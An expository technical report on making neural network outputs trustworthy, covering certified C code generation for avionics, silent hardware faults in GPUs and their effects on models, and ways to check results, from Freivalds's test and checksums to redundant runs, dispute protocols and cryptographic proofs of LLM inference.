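De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) developed ACETONE, a program that writes C code for neural networks in aircraft, because no accepted process provided the level of confidence in machine learning that is usual for safety-critical software. ACETONE reads a description of a trained network, orders the layers so that each receives its inputs before it runs, and fills in a C template for each layer. For the digit classifier, the C code would be little more than two nested loops, one over the ten digits and one over the 64 pixels.

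Code like this specifies many details that a graph leaves open. The loops fix the order of addition, and a strict compiler such as CompCert will preserve it, so an interval verifier could use the same order. A reviewer can also compare the code with the network layer by layer.

Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, say that the C code ACETONE generates preserves the network's meaning because it performs the operations in the network's description and its outputs are very close to those of the training software. This is a weaker claim than CompCert's, since nobody has proved that ACETONE, a Python program, always generates correct C code. An error in one of its templates could affect every network that uses that template.

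Valot, Fabre and colleagues tested ACETONE on a network with three ordinary layers that estimates the loads on an aircraft. On the T1042 chip, the network's 32-bit output differed from the trained model's by at most 7 × 10⁻⁷ over 2,000 samples, well within their error budget of 0.015. The strictest requirement was on R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains.

The formula behind that budget allows too much error because it assumes that the program's error is the same for every input, so that overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Errors that always moved the estimate further from the truth would do more damage. With such errors taken into account, the published averages give a safe limit of about 0.003. ACETONE's largest difference was still thousands of times smaller, so the conclusion holds for this network, but a less precise number format could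 pass the published test and fail the corrected one.

An aircraft system also has to answer in time. ACETONE's loops have fixed lengths, so the analysis tool OTAWA can calculate a limit on the running time from the program and a model of the chip. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues wanted to run an image network based on GoogLeNet on a Texas Instruments chip with four processor cores, but OTAWA had no model of that chip. They calculated limits for a simpler chip, so those limits are not guaranteed to hold on the Texas Instruments one.

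Using four cores instead of one made the network only about 8% faster, because two large layers ran before the work could be divided. The cores also competed for memory, and loading the input took more than three times as many cycles as on one core. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues did not analyse this interference, but planned to cover it by adding a margin to the time limits. Even with four cores, one image took 2.2 billion cycles, or 2.2 seconds at 1 GHz.

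### Why large models do not fit this route

ACETONE's approach works best when the network is small enough for a simple processor, the weights rarely change, and engineers can obtain all the source code. A large language model is too large for such a processor. At one multiplication per cycle, the 900 MHz T1042 would need at least 78 seconds per token to run a model that has 70 billion weights and uses each one once per token, even if the weights fitted in its memory.

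Such models therefore run on GPUs, for which much of the evidence is unavailable. A reviewer cannot trace a requirement into a closed library such as cuBLAS. The arithmetic is often undocumented, and undocumented scheduling makes it hard to put an upper bound on the running time. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say aviation is not yet ready to put dedicated accelerators on board.

The software above the GPU is also hard to verify. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), a collection of test problems for software verifiers, uses plain C code from tools for small embedded chips. It excludes PyTorch and TensorFlow because they combine several programming languages in a structure that automated verifiers cannot easily analyse.

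Updates are another obstacle. The weight estimator's engineers can retrain their network without changing the program, as long as the new weights stay within stated limits. A language model's provider may also change the program, the libraries and the chips, and each change could invalidate tests or proofs that took months to produce. The draft aviation standard would not cover most current language models, because their training usually includes reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a later edition.

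A provider could handle updates by freezing one version of everything for a safety-critical customer. The provider would then need the libraries' source code and the chip's exact rounding and timing rules, which only the manufacturer can supply for most GPUs.

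## How often does hardware miscompute, and do networks tolerate it?

A provider who had those rules would still know only what the chip's designers intended, and a few copies of a chip may not match its design, even if that design has been verified.

### How a correct design becomes a faulty chip

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes three causes of lasting hardware faults. A chip may leave the factory with a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed, it may have a weak part that fails early in use, or its transistors and the wires between them may degrade with age.

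In the simplest case, a defect leaves a wire stuck at 0 or 1. This causes errors only when a calculation needs the other value, so the chip may still get most results right. Other defects slow down a signal, which has to arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock. A slightly slow signal may arrive in time while the chip is cool, but too late when the chip heats up or its voltage drops.

A sound chip can also make a mistake. A high-energy particle may strike it and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a soft error. They sort faults by how long they last:

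- A *transient* fault happens once and leaves no damage, like a particle strike.
- An *intermittent* fault comes from a lasting defect but appears only under some conditions, such as heat, heavy load or particular numbers.
- A *permanent* fault, such as a stuck wire, is there all the time.

Hardware detects or repairs many errors. For example, server memory often stores extra check bits, called an error-correcting code. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, explain that the usual codes repair one flipped bit and detect two, but can miss three or more. These codes also don't protect against a mistake in the calculation itself, because the memory then correctly stores a wrong number.

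### How many chips are affected

Silent data corruption became a public concern in 2021, when engineers at Meta and Google published similar reports on it. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) described the company's search for such errors across hundreds of thousands of machines, including a case in which rows went missing from a database. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work as showing that the errors came from defects in individual devices and appeared at certain temperatures or levels of use.

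Infobae's *Los fallos "silenciosos" de los chips ponen a prueba a los fabricantes* (2026) reports University of Athens research, according to which companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba found that about one processor in a thousand can make silent errors. Manufacturers catch 95% to 99% of faults before sale, and the silent errors come from the faults they miss. The companies have to extrapolate because they can't count errors that go unnoticed.

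Meta (2025) gives a similar figure for its newer hardware, about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors. Meta links the higher figure to the denser silicon in accelerators. But ordinary processors have about the same reported rate, so density can't be the whole explanation. Meta doesn't say how long it counted faults for, so the figure can't be converted into errors per hour or per answer.

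During 54 days of training Llama 3, a Meta language model with 405 billion weights, about 16,000 GPUs had 419 unplanned interruptions, according to Lockwood's summary of the training log. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, and silent data corruption caused 6. That is one known case of corruption per 144,000 GPU-days, or nearly 400 years of work by a single GPU. The log counts only corruption that engineers noticed and that stopped the run, so the true rate was probably higher. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models.

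Newer figures often combine all kinds of failure. According to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*, Meta's Prometheus cluster at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day per 8,000 accelerators. A year later, it had about 11 a day per 8,000, compared with about 4 for the Llama 3 run. Large clusters therefore fail daily, but these figures don't measure how often they fail silently.

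A user also can't tell from a rate per device how often her own answers are wrong. Suppose each user relies on one chip, one chip in a thousand is defective, and each defective chip changes one answer in 100. Hardware then changes only one answer in 100,000 across all users, but those errors all fall on one user in a thousand, who gets a changed answer in every 100 and sees no sign that her chip is defective. At the same defect rate, a large cluster would almost certainly contain defective chips, with about 16 among 16,000 accelerators.

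### One flipped bit in a weight

The effect of an error depends heavily on which bit it changes. A 32-bit floating-point number stores its sign in one bit, its exponent in eight and its significant digits (the significand) in 23. In the digit classifier, a weight of 0.2 might connect one pixel to the score for "one". Suppose the image shows a seven, the pixel has its full brightness of 1, and the score for "seven" is 0.5 higher than the score for "one". The table shows the effect of flipping a single bit of the weight.

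| Flipped bit | New weight | Lead of "seven" over "one" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lowest significand bit | 0.199999988 | 0.500000015 |
| Highest significand bit | 0.1375 | 0.5625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.7 |
| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ | −6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Sign bit | −0.2 | 0.9 |

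Two of the 32 possible flips change the answer. A slightly larger lead would have survived the change to 0.8, but no realistic lead would survive a flip of the highest exponent bit, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The same flip has this effect on every nonzero weight between −1 and 1, because its highest exponent bit is 0.

Whether anyone notices the error depends on the input. If the pixel is black, the product is zero, so the huge weight has no effect. If the same flip hits a positive weight for "seven", the classifier outputs "seven" whenever that pixel is lit, so it gets every such seven right and almost everything else wrong.

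Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, saw this jump in a language model. They ran six models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, on an NVIDIA A100 GPU and flipped bits in its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation. In one run, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the error spread until the model's output changed.

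Chai and colleagues made 500 runs for each bit position they tested. Flips in the low bits silently changed the output in fewer than 1% of runs, while flips in the highest exponent bit did so in up to 24.2% of runs in one family of models. They counted any change in any token, so not all of these outputs were wrong answers. Low-bit flips still crashed the program in about 17% of runs, because registers also hold memory addresses, where every bit can matter. A crash is inconvenient, but it doesn't leave the user relying on a wrong answer.

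With one random bit flip per run, 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a different output, rising to 85.6% with eight flips. Of 200 silent cases traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses, such as when the GPU wrote a correct number to the wrong place.

Several features of a network help it absorb small errors. ReLU turns any negative number into zero, so an error that leaves the number negative disappears. Many models also normalise their values, rescaling a list of numbers to a standard size. Errors that reached the output of a normalisation step generally changed the model's output less than 2% of the time. For the last layer, which produces the token scores, the figure exceeded 18% in one model, probably because no later layer could absorb the error. Normalisation can fail to absorb a very large error. If one number in a list becomes 10³⁷, rescaling leaves the others close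 to zero and loses the information they carried.

It is unclear whether larger models tolerate errors better. In Chai and colleagues' overall results, the larger model of each family crashed or changed its output less often than the smaller one. Altenbernd and colleagues cite another study of language models that found no benefit from size.

### What a defective GPU gets wrong

A single flipped bit is a reasonable model of a particle strike, but a manufacturing defect can have quite different effects. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, the circuits that combine individual bits. They fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran a small program and compared its output with the correct one. They used 63 programs, mostly sums and matrix multiplications in various number formats, and more than three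 million hours of simulator time.

About 25,000 of the simulated faults silently corrupted a program's output, and another 28,000 made the program hang or raised an alarm. The silent faults produced about 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per fault. Faults in the circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output from one of the GPU's processing blocks.

Just over half of the wrong values were zeros, and 48% were ordinary numbers with some bits flipped. Only 1% were infinity or the special code for "not a number", which software can easily recognise. Fewer than 40% of the numbers with flipped bits had just one flipped bit, compared with 72% to 98% in an earlier study of ordinary processors.

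A wrong zero is hard to spot because zero is a normal result. Suppose the digit classifier should score "seven" at 4.1 and "one" at 3.6. If a fault replaces the 4.1 with zero, the classifier answers "one", and none of the scores looks impossible. However, the simulated faults flipped exponent bits less often than low significand bits, so the most destructive errors in the table may be among the rarer ones.

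The share of zeros may differ in real networks. Tung and colleagues' programs started with output memory full of zeros, and a fault that cancelled a calculation left those zeros in place. In a running network, the same memory might hold numbers from an earlier calculation, so the fault would leave wrong, nonzero values. The simulated GPU also had only two processing blocks. Because the programs were not neural networks, the study cannot show how a network responds to the errors, though it is good evidence about their form.

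### Training on faulty machines

Most experiments on how networks respond to hardware faults concern training. A fault during training changes the weights before the network is tested, whereas a fault in use occurs after all the tests. After training, a developer can test the finished network and obtain certificates for it on sound machines, and this evidence applies to the final weights, however they arose.

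A cloud provider lent Ma and colleagues 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent errors, and they compared these with 15 healthy ones. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines produced identical results down to the last bit, and any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. They then trained the same language model on a faulty and a healthy machine at the same time.

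In one experiment, three of the 15 machines made no errors. On the other 12, the share of wrong values in one type of calculation ranged from less than one in 100 trillion to about 3%. Some wrong values were more than a trillion times too large. Yet the errors never changed the gradient, the list of adjustments that training makes to the weights at each step, by more than 5.1% of its size.

When Ma and colleagues trained a model from scratch, its measured error was almost the same on faulty and healthy machines, although the weights drifted apart. They also adapted an existing model with 7 billion weights to six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models adapted on faulty machines did about as well as those adapted on healthy ones, and their answers changed no more than they would have if the training examples had been shuffled differently. But on one faulty machine the training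 error jumped near the end, and the finished model got every test question in one set wrong. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier, and training recovered.

The experiment also showed that measuring errors can hide them. To compare each intermediate result, the researchers had to make the machines wait for each other, which reduced the load on the chips. One machine rarely erred under this reduced load, but it erred at every training step when the researchers compared results less often. All 15 machines had failed the provider's tests, so the sample excluded machines whose defects those tests miss.

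Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults instead of using real ones so that they could test many. They simulated permanent faults in the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, collected more than 6,000 patterns of error, and replayed them during 7,664 complete training runs. The models were two small versions of GPT-2, an older language model, with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which behaved as if defective. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. Lower is better, and the smaller model scored 28.54 without faults.

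Between 57% and 76% of runs finished within 1% of the fault-free result, depending on the model and the number format. The defect had no measurable effect when it corrupted no more than one training step in 100. When it corrupted every step of training in FP16, a 16-bit format, the typical run still finished at 28.58, but one run in 20 finished at 192.4 or worse. Those runs did not crash, so a developer who watched only for crashes would have kept a very poor model.

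The number format changed how runs failed. These are the results for the smaller model.

| Format | Crashed | Finished with changed perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| bfloat16 | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 41.9% | 0.5% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because its finished models varied least, but it also had the most ruined runs. Someone who has to rely on the finished model may still prefer it, since a crash wastes time but a silently damaged model can reach users. Perplexity didn't reveal all of the damage, because some of the larger models had nearly normal perplexity but did measurably worse on tests of reading and reasoning.

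These models are tiny by current standards. The study also weighted single-bit flips more heavily than multi-bit patterns, even though Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips were the minority. The two studies share several researchers, mostly from NVIDIA, so they are not independent.

Altenbernd and colleagues also found that the effect of a fault depends on how often it occurs. They trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps on one GPU while flipping bits in its matrix multiplications. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. The table shows the model's final error when they repeatedly flipped one exponent bit in a gradient calculation.

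| Steps with a fault | Final error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

The researchers acknowledge that all of these rates are far higher than those in the field. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass, where the network computes its output, did little lasting harm, whereas *LLM-PRISM* found such faults among the most damaging. One possible reason is that the error patterns in *LLM-PRISM* could corrupt a whole patch of values at once.

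### Are networks naturally fault-tolerant?

For training, Tyagi and colleagues accept the common claim that neural networks naturally tolerate hardware errors, but only for occasional transient faults and not for recurring defects. They give the usual reasons for this tolerance: training is already random, software limits unusually large updates, and one error has little effect among billions of adjustments. Meta goes further and calls this natural resilience inadequate in most realistic cases, though it publishes no figures to support that.

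The experiments support a limited form of the claim, that most faults do little harm. But average accuracy can stay high even when some faults make a network useless, as the digit classifier shows. Its 640 weights contain 20,480 bits. Suppose that half of the weights are positive, that all lie between −1 and 1, and that every pixel is at least dimly lit. Flipping the highest exponent bit of any of the 320 positive weights makes the classifier give the same answer for every image, so its accuracy falls to about 10%. The same flip in a negative weight stops the classifier from ever choosing one of the digits, which leaves accuracy at about 87%. If all other flips were harmless, average accuracy after one random flip would still be about 95%, compared with 97% before.

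A robustness certificate doesn't rule out those 320 flips, because it assumes that the weights stay the same and that the machine makes no errors, except rounding errors if it includes a bound on them. Slack in the certificate covers only small faults. In the earlier example, "seven" kept a lead of 0.1 after the worst change to the pixels, so a fault that moved one weight by less than about 0.1 could not overturn the prediction. A flip that moves a weight by 10³⁷ can overturn it, and no certificate for a useful network has that much slack.

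An engineer can limit the damage from a bit flip by storing weights as 8-bit integers, where one flip changes the value by at most 128 of its 256 steps. If the steps cover weights from −1 to 1, that is a change of at most about 1, and a verifier could in principle check every such change. But the machine adds the products in 32-bit integers, where one flip can still change the total by about two billion. A clamp like the one in the helicopter weight estimator would cut a very large value down to 1 if the fault came before the clamp. Neither measure protects against a stuck wire that corrupts thousands of values together.

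The certificate for an ordinary floating-point network therefore holds provided the hardware makes no serious error during the run. The probability of such an error has to be estimated from field data, which currently give a rough number of defective devices and hardly any information about errors per answer. The probability is probably tiny for most users of a small network. But a service that runs a model on thousands of accelerators should expect some wrong calculations, and Meta warns that one persistent fault can affect thousands of users before engineers find the faulty device.

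Field data on natural errors also don't show how vulnerable a machine is to deliberate faults, which matters when strangers share the machine. Security researchers have induced memory errors on a GPU and sharply reduced the accuracy of the models running on it. Random faults rarely hit the few bits that matter most, but an attacker looks for those bits. Error-correcting memory makes such an attack harder because it repairs single bit flips, though it can miss larger groups of flips.

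## Can an output be checked without trusting the machine that produced it?

A user who can't tell whether her chip is defective can still check its answers if checking takes much less computation than calculating. She can then run the check on a slower machine that she has better reasons to trust. Many calculations have this property. For example, finding two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer only requires multiplying 83 by 97. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds discovered a fast way to check matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network.

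### Freivalds's test

Suppose a machine receives two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. The user picks a vector r of n random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. She calculates Br, multiplies it by A, and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two always agree in exact arithmetic.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty machine returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), the user gets A(Br) = (41, 93) but Cr = (41, 94), so she detects the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), because the column containing the error is multiplied by zero. Of the four possible vectors, the two whose second entry is 1 reveal the error.

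The test does at least this well for any error. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry dⱼ, and the test misses the error only if that row gives

dⱼrⱼ + (the sum of the row's other terms) = 0.

Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of rⱼ satisfies this equation. Since rⱼ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the test misses the error with probability at most 1/2. After 20 rounds with fresh vectors, the chance of missing it every time is below one in a million. A user who draws each entry from a million different values gets a similar guarantee in one round.

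Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices by the ordinary method takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion. One round of the test takes three matrix-vector products, or 3 × 4,096² multiplications, about 50 million. One round therefore takes about 1,365 times fewer multiplications than the ordinary method, and 20 rounds take about 68 times fewer.

The user has to choose r after the machine returns C. A malicious machine with access to r in advance could add an error to C that the check would miss.

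A language model that writes one token at a time for one user multiplies a single vector x by a weight matrix W, so computing Wr afresh for each token would take as many multiplications as computing xW. Because the weights don't change, the user can calculate Wr once, keep r secret, and compare (xW)r with x(Wr) for every token. For 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each comparison takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The user should choose nonzero entries for r from a wide range, because r is reused and a zero would hide errors in the same entry of xW every time.

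### What a tolerance lets through

On a floating-point machine, A(Br) and Cr usually differ slightly even when nothing has gone wrong, so the user must accept differences up to some tolerance. Errors smaller than the tolerance can pass the check.

*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) draws the entries of r from a normal distribution, which makes the effect easy to calculate. If one row of C contains errors d₁ to dₙ, the difference they cause in that row is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation

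σ = √(d₁² + … + dₙ²).

Leaving aside rounding in the test itself, an error with σ a hundred times the tolerance goes undetected in about 0.8% of rounds. If σ equals the tolerance, the error goes undetected in 68% of rounds, and if σ is a tenth of the tolerance, it almost always does. Extra rounds help in the first two cases but hardly at all in the third.

A user can set the tolerance from measurements or from the rounding bound that holds for any order of addition. With the bound, a correct product always passes if the machine meets the bound's assumptions, but the tolerance can be very loose. Suppose a row contains 4,096 outputs, all close to 1 and each rounded to bfloat16, and the user checks their sum. Rounding could change the sum by up to 4,096/256 = 16, so a tolerance that allows for the worst case would miss a fault that replaced one output with zero. Most of the rounding errors typically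 cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. A tolerance of 0.5 would catch the wrong zero, but a correct product could then fail the check.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) takes the second approach. It sets the tolerance at three times the rounding error measured on a given chip at a given precision. In one test, a corrupted product gave a difference of 0.00201, above the tolerance of 0.000606, so the check rejected it. The check also rejected products in an 8-bit format when it used the tolerance for a more precise format, although the chip had worked as intended. The software then recalculated those products with 32-bit addition.

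### Checksums inside the multiplication

Engineers can build a similar test into the multiplication. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham proposed this method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, in 1984. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) explains it for a product Y = AW. The machine adds the rows of A into a single row c and multiplies c by W. The result should equal the column totals of Y.

For the digit classifier, adding up the weights is easier. Before deployment, an engineer adds the ten weights attached to each pixel, which gives 64 totals, and also adds the ten offsets. For each image, the machine multiplies each pixel by its total, sums the products, and adds the offset total. The result should match the sum of the ten scores. This takes 64 multiplications, compared with 640 to compute the scores themselves. The check detects any single score that is wrong by more than the tolerance,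 but it misses errors that cancel, such as +1 and −1. Because the engineer calculated the totals in advance, it can also detect a weight that later changed in memory.

With checksums on both rows and columns, the machine can also correct an error. In the two-by-two example, the totals of the second row and second column are both too high by 1. The wrong entry is where they cross, so the machine can subtract 1 from it.

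For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, a column checksum adds only about 0.05% to the arithmetic. The slowdown can be much greater, because the machine has to read numbers from memory again, and in language models reading memory often takes longer than arithmetic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* also points out that engineers would have to rewrite many GPU routines by hand. It therefore protects only selected layers and estimates the overhead by counting operations instead of timing them. Model size is not an obstacle, since each multiplication has its own checksum.

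Checksums are better at catching accidental faults than dishonest providers. They usually run on the suspect chip, so one defect may affect both the matrix product and its check. Just over half of the wrong values in Tung and colleagues' simulations were zeros, and a fault that sets a whole block of outputs and its checksum to zero would pass because the outputs would still add up to the checksum. Softmax, normalisation and other non-linear steps need separate protection. Checksums also can't detect whether the compiler chose the wrong matrices to multiply. Low precision limits checksums too. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) reports that Ma and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested checksums during training.

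### Running the network twice

Repeating the whole computation checks every step, including the non-linear ones. A second copy of the same chip may expose a manufacturing defect. To catch a design flaw or a miscompilation, the user needs what engineers call diverse redundancy, which means changing the hardware design or the compiler, as Nicely advised.

The comparison again needs a tolerance. If each machine's score is within E of the exact value, the two scores can differ by at most 2E. In the earlier example with 1,000 products, 2E is about 0.006, so a larger difference proves that at least one machine broke the assumptions behind the bound. Identifying which one requires a third run or some other evidence. If the machines agree and the leading class is ahead by more than the tolerance, either their answer matches the theoretical model's or both machines have made similar errors, perhaps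 because of something they share.

According to *TAO*, always taking a majority vote requires two to three times the resources of a single run. For language models, though, a second run can be much faster than the first, because the first machine must write its answer one token at a time, while a checker that already has the text can process all the tokens together. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured both speeds for a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. The system read a 4,096-token prompt in 1.3 seconds and then took 37 milliseconds for each new token. At that speed, writing 4,096 tokens would take about 150 seconds, so a checker could review them in about 1% of the time. The time saved is smaller when the first machine writes answers for many users at once.

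*TOPLOC* uses this kind of check. The provider sends a compressed record of some of the numbers inside the model, and a checker with its own copy of the model compares them with its own results. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas the uncompressed numbers from a Llama model with 8 billion weights take 262 kilobytes. In the paper's tests, the check caught every change of prompt or precision without a false alarm, even across different types of GPU. These results are good evidence that it detects substitutions, which alter many numbers, but weaker evidence that it would detect a small fault that changes one close decision between tokens.

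Checking an output by repeating the computation also fails if the checkers don't run the model. *VeriLLM* (2025) warns of this problem, which it calls the "verifier's dilemma". If cheating is rare and checkers earn a fee for reporting agreement, each can save money by reporting agreement without doing the work.

### Settling a dispute over one operation

*TAO* describes a system of the same name that repeats a computation only when someone asks for it. The provider runs the model and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, graph, input and output. If nobody objects within a set time, the result becomes final.

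A challenger who runs the model and gets a noticeably different result from the provider's can start a dispute. The provider divides the model's computation graph into parts and commits to the numbers that pass between them. The challenger picks the first part whose output differs too much from her own. They repeat this process on that part until one operation remains, such as a matrix multiplication, whose inputs they agree on. With two parts per round, a graph of 2,048 operations takes 11 rounds.

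A referee then compares the disputed output with an acceptance region, the range of results that machines could produce by running the operation as specified. TAO has two such regions for each operation. One comes from a theoretical bound on rounding error, and the other comes from running each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU and tripling the largest differences observed. For language models, the measured region is 100 to 1,000 times narrower than the theoretical one. If an output falls within the theoretical region, a committee can rerun that operation and vote on whether the output also falls within the measured one.

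The researchers tested both regions by changing the numbers inside a model as much as each region allowed, trying to make the model choose a particular wrong answer. The worst-case rounding bound gave poor protection: these attacks succeeded up to 12.6% of the time on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an older language model. A tighter bound, which assumes that rounding errors are random and independent, reduced these figures to 2.4% and zero. No attack succeeded within the measured region. None of 1,000 honest runs per model triggered a dispute, which suggests with about 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.3% for similar inputs and the same GPUs.

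A bound can be correct for every operation and still be too loose to test the whole network well. An accidental fault is much less likely than an attacker to shift thousands of numbers in the most damaging direction.

In ordinary use, TAO slowed Qwen3-8B, the largest language model tested, by 0.3%. In a dispute, the challenger must do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one run of the model. These results are for 32-bit arithmetic that follows IEEE 754. Many services use lower precision, and new chips or libraries would need new measurements.

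TAO also depends on someone challenging wrong results. Challengers need the weights and similar hardware, and the committee must have an honest majority. To make challenges worthwhile, the provider leaves a deposit, and a successful challenger receives part of it. The system can also audit results at random. If challenges and audits catch 5% of cheating, the penalty has to be more than 20 times what the provider saves by cheating. A penalty that large may deter a company from cheating, but it doesn't prevent accidental errors, such as those from a defective chip. At the same rate of checking, about 95% of accidental errors would become final.

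### Interactive proofs

A user who cannot rerun the model can ask the provider for a mathematical proof that it ran correctly. In an interactive proof, the user asks random questions, and a provider with a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass the user's checks. The proof uses arithmetic in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. This arithmetic involves no rounding, so the user can test for exact equality.

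Many such proofs use a procedure called sumcheck. In an example with p = 101 and g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, the provider claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The provider adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 7x + 2. The user puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The user picks a random value, say x = 5, where 7x + 2 equals 37. The provider sends g(5, y), which is 15y + 11. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
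3. The user picks another random value, say y = 4, where 15y + 11 equals 71. She calculates g(5, 4) herself and also gets 71, so she accepts.

A provider who claimed 12 would have to send a different first formula, such as 8x + 2. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at the user's random x, which the provider must then defend. At x = 5, it gives 42 instead of 37. The chance that a false claim goes undetected is at most 2 in 101, and real systems use fields so large that this chance is negligible.

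Sumcheck saves no work on a sum of four terms, but each extra variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round. With 30 variables, the user can check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds. Every output of a layer is a sum of products, so sumcheck can reduce a claim about the outputs to a claim about the layer's inputs and weights. Repeating this from the last layer back to the first leaves claims about the original input and the weights, which the user can check directly.

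In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) applied interactive proofs to networks with three and four layers, which reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST and 75.22% on a speech recognition task. They report low run-time overhead for both the prover and the verifier. But the method covers only networks built from additions and multiplications, so the networks can use squaring as an activation function but not ReLU, which compares its input with zero.

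The user no longer has to trust the provider's compiler, libraries or chip, because an error in any of them would almost certainly make the proof fail. She still has to trust her own computer, the program that checks the proof, her source of random numbers and her copy of the weights.

### Proofs for large language models

In newer systems, the provider computes each random challenge itself from a cryptographic hash of everything it has sent so far, so the proof requires no exchange with the user and anyone can check it later. The provider also publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the user learns that the claim is true but nothing else about the weights. For non-linear functions, many systems prove that each pair of input and output appears in a table.

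Solberg reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, could prove the output of models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. The zkLLM figures in the table come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

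| System | Model | Proving speed on a GPU | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens per second | 19 MB | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

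Proving an answer still takes far more computing time than producing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and about 90 times as long as a fast 8-bit floating-point version of the same model takes to answer. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, which might be acceptable for an audit or an important decision but not for every message to a chatbot.

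These proofs cover an integer function derived from the original model. Sable's function fixes every rounding step, and its proof does not cover the floating-point model. On a standard set of texts, the two chose the same next token 86.3% of the time. The integer versions of two newer models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. A provider can serve the integer function directly, so that the proof covers what the user received. Solberg built software that does this, and it generated text as fast as the 8-bit floating-point version for one user and at 79% of that version's speed for 32 users.

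If the provider serves the floating-point model instead, a proof about the integer function gives little assurance about the answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the first choice of FlashProve's integer model at every token. FlashProve offers a looser test that accepts some other tokens, but passing it gives weaker assurance. FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one token per request, although the researchers found no measurable slowdown when they checked every token of a reply.

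Using a finite field creates another risk. With p = 101, the sum 60 + 60 comes out as 19, so a carelessly designed system could accept 19 as the answer. Solberg therefore had to prove limits on every intermediate number to ensure that any equation true in the field is also true for ordinary integers.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to produce proofs for models running in their usual floating-point formats. One such proof, for a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song tested the system's acceptance rules on millions of results from honest runs and found no false rejections, but this doesn't show how large an error the rules would accept. The paper is a single-author preprint, and part of the argument that the system's faster version keeps secret data hidden is still unresolved.

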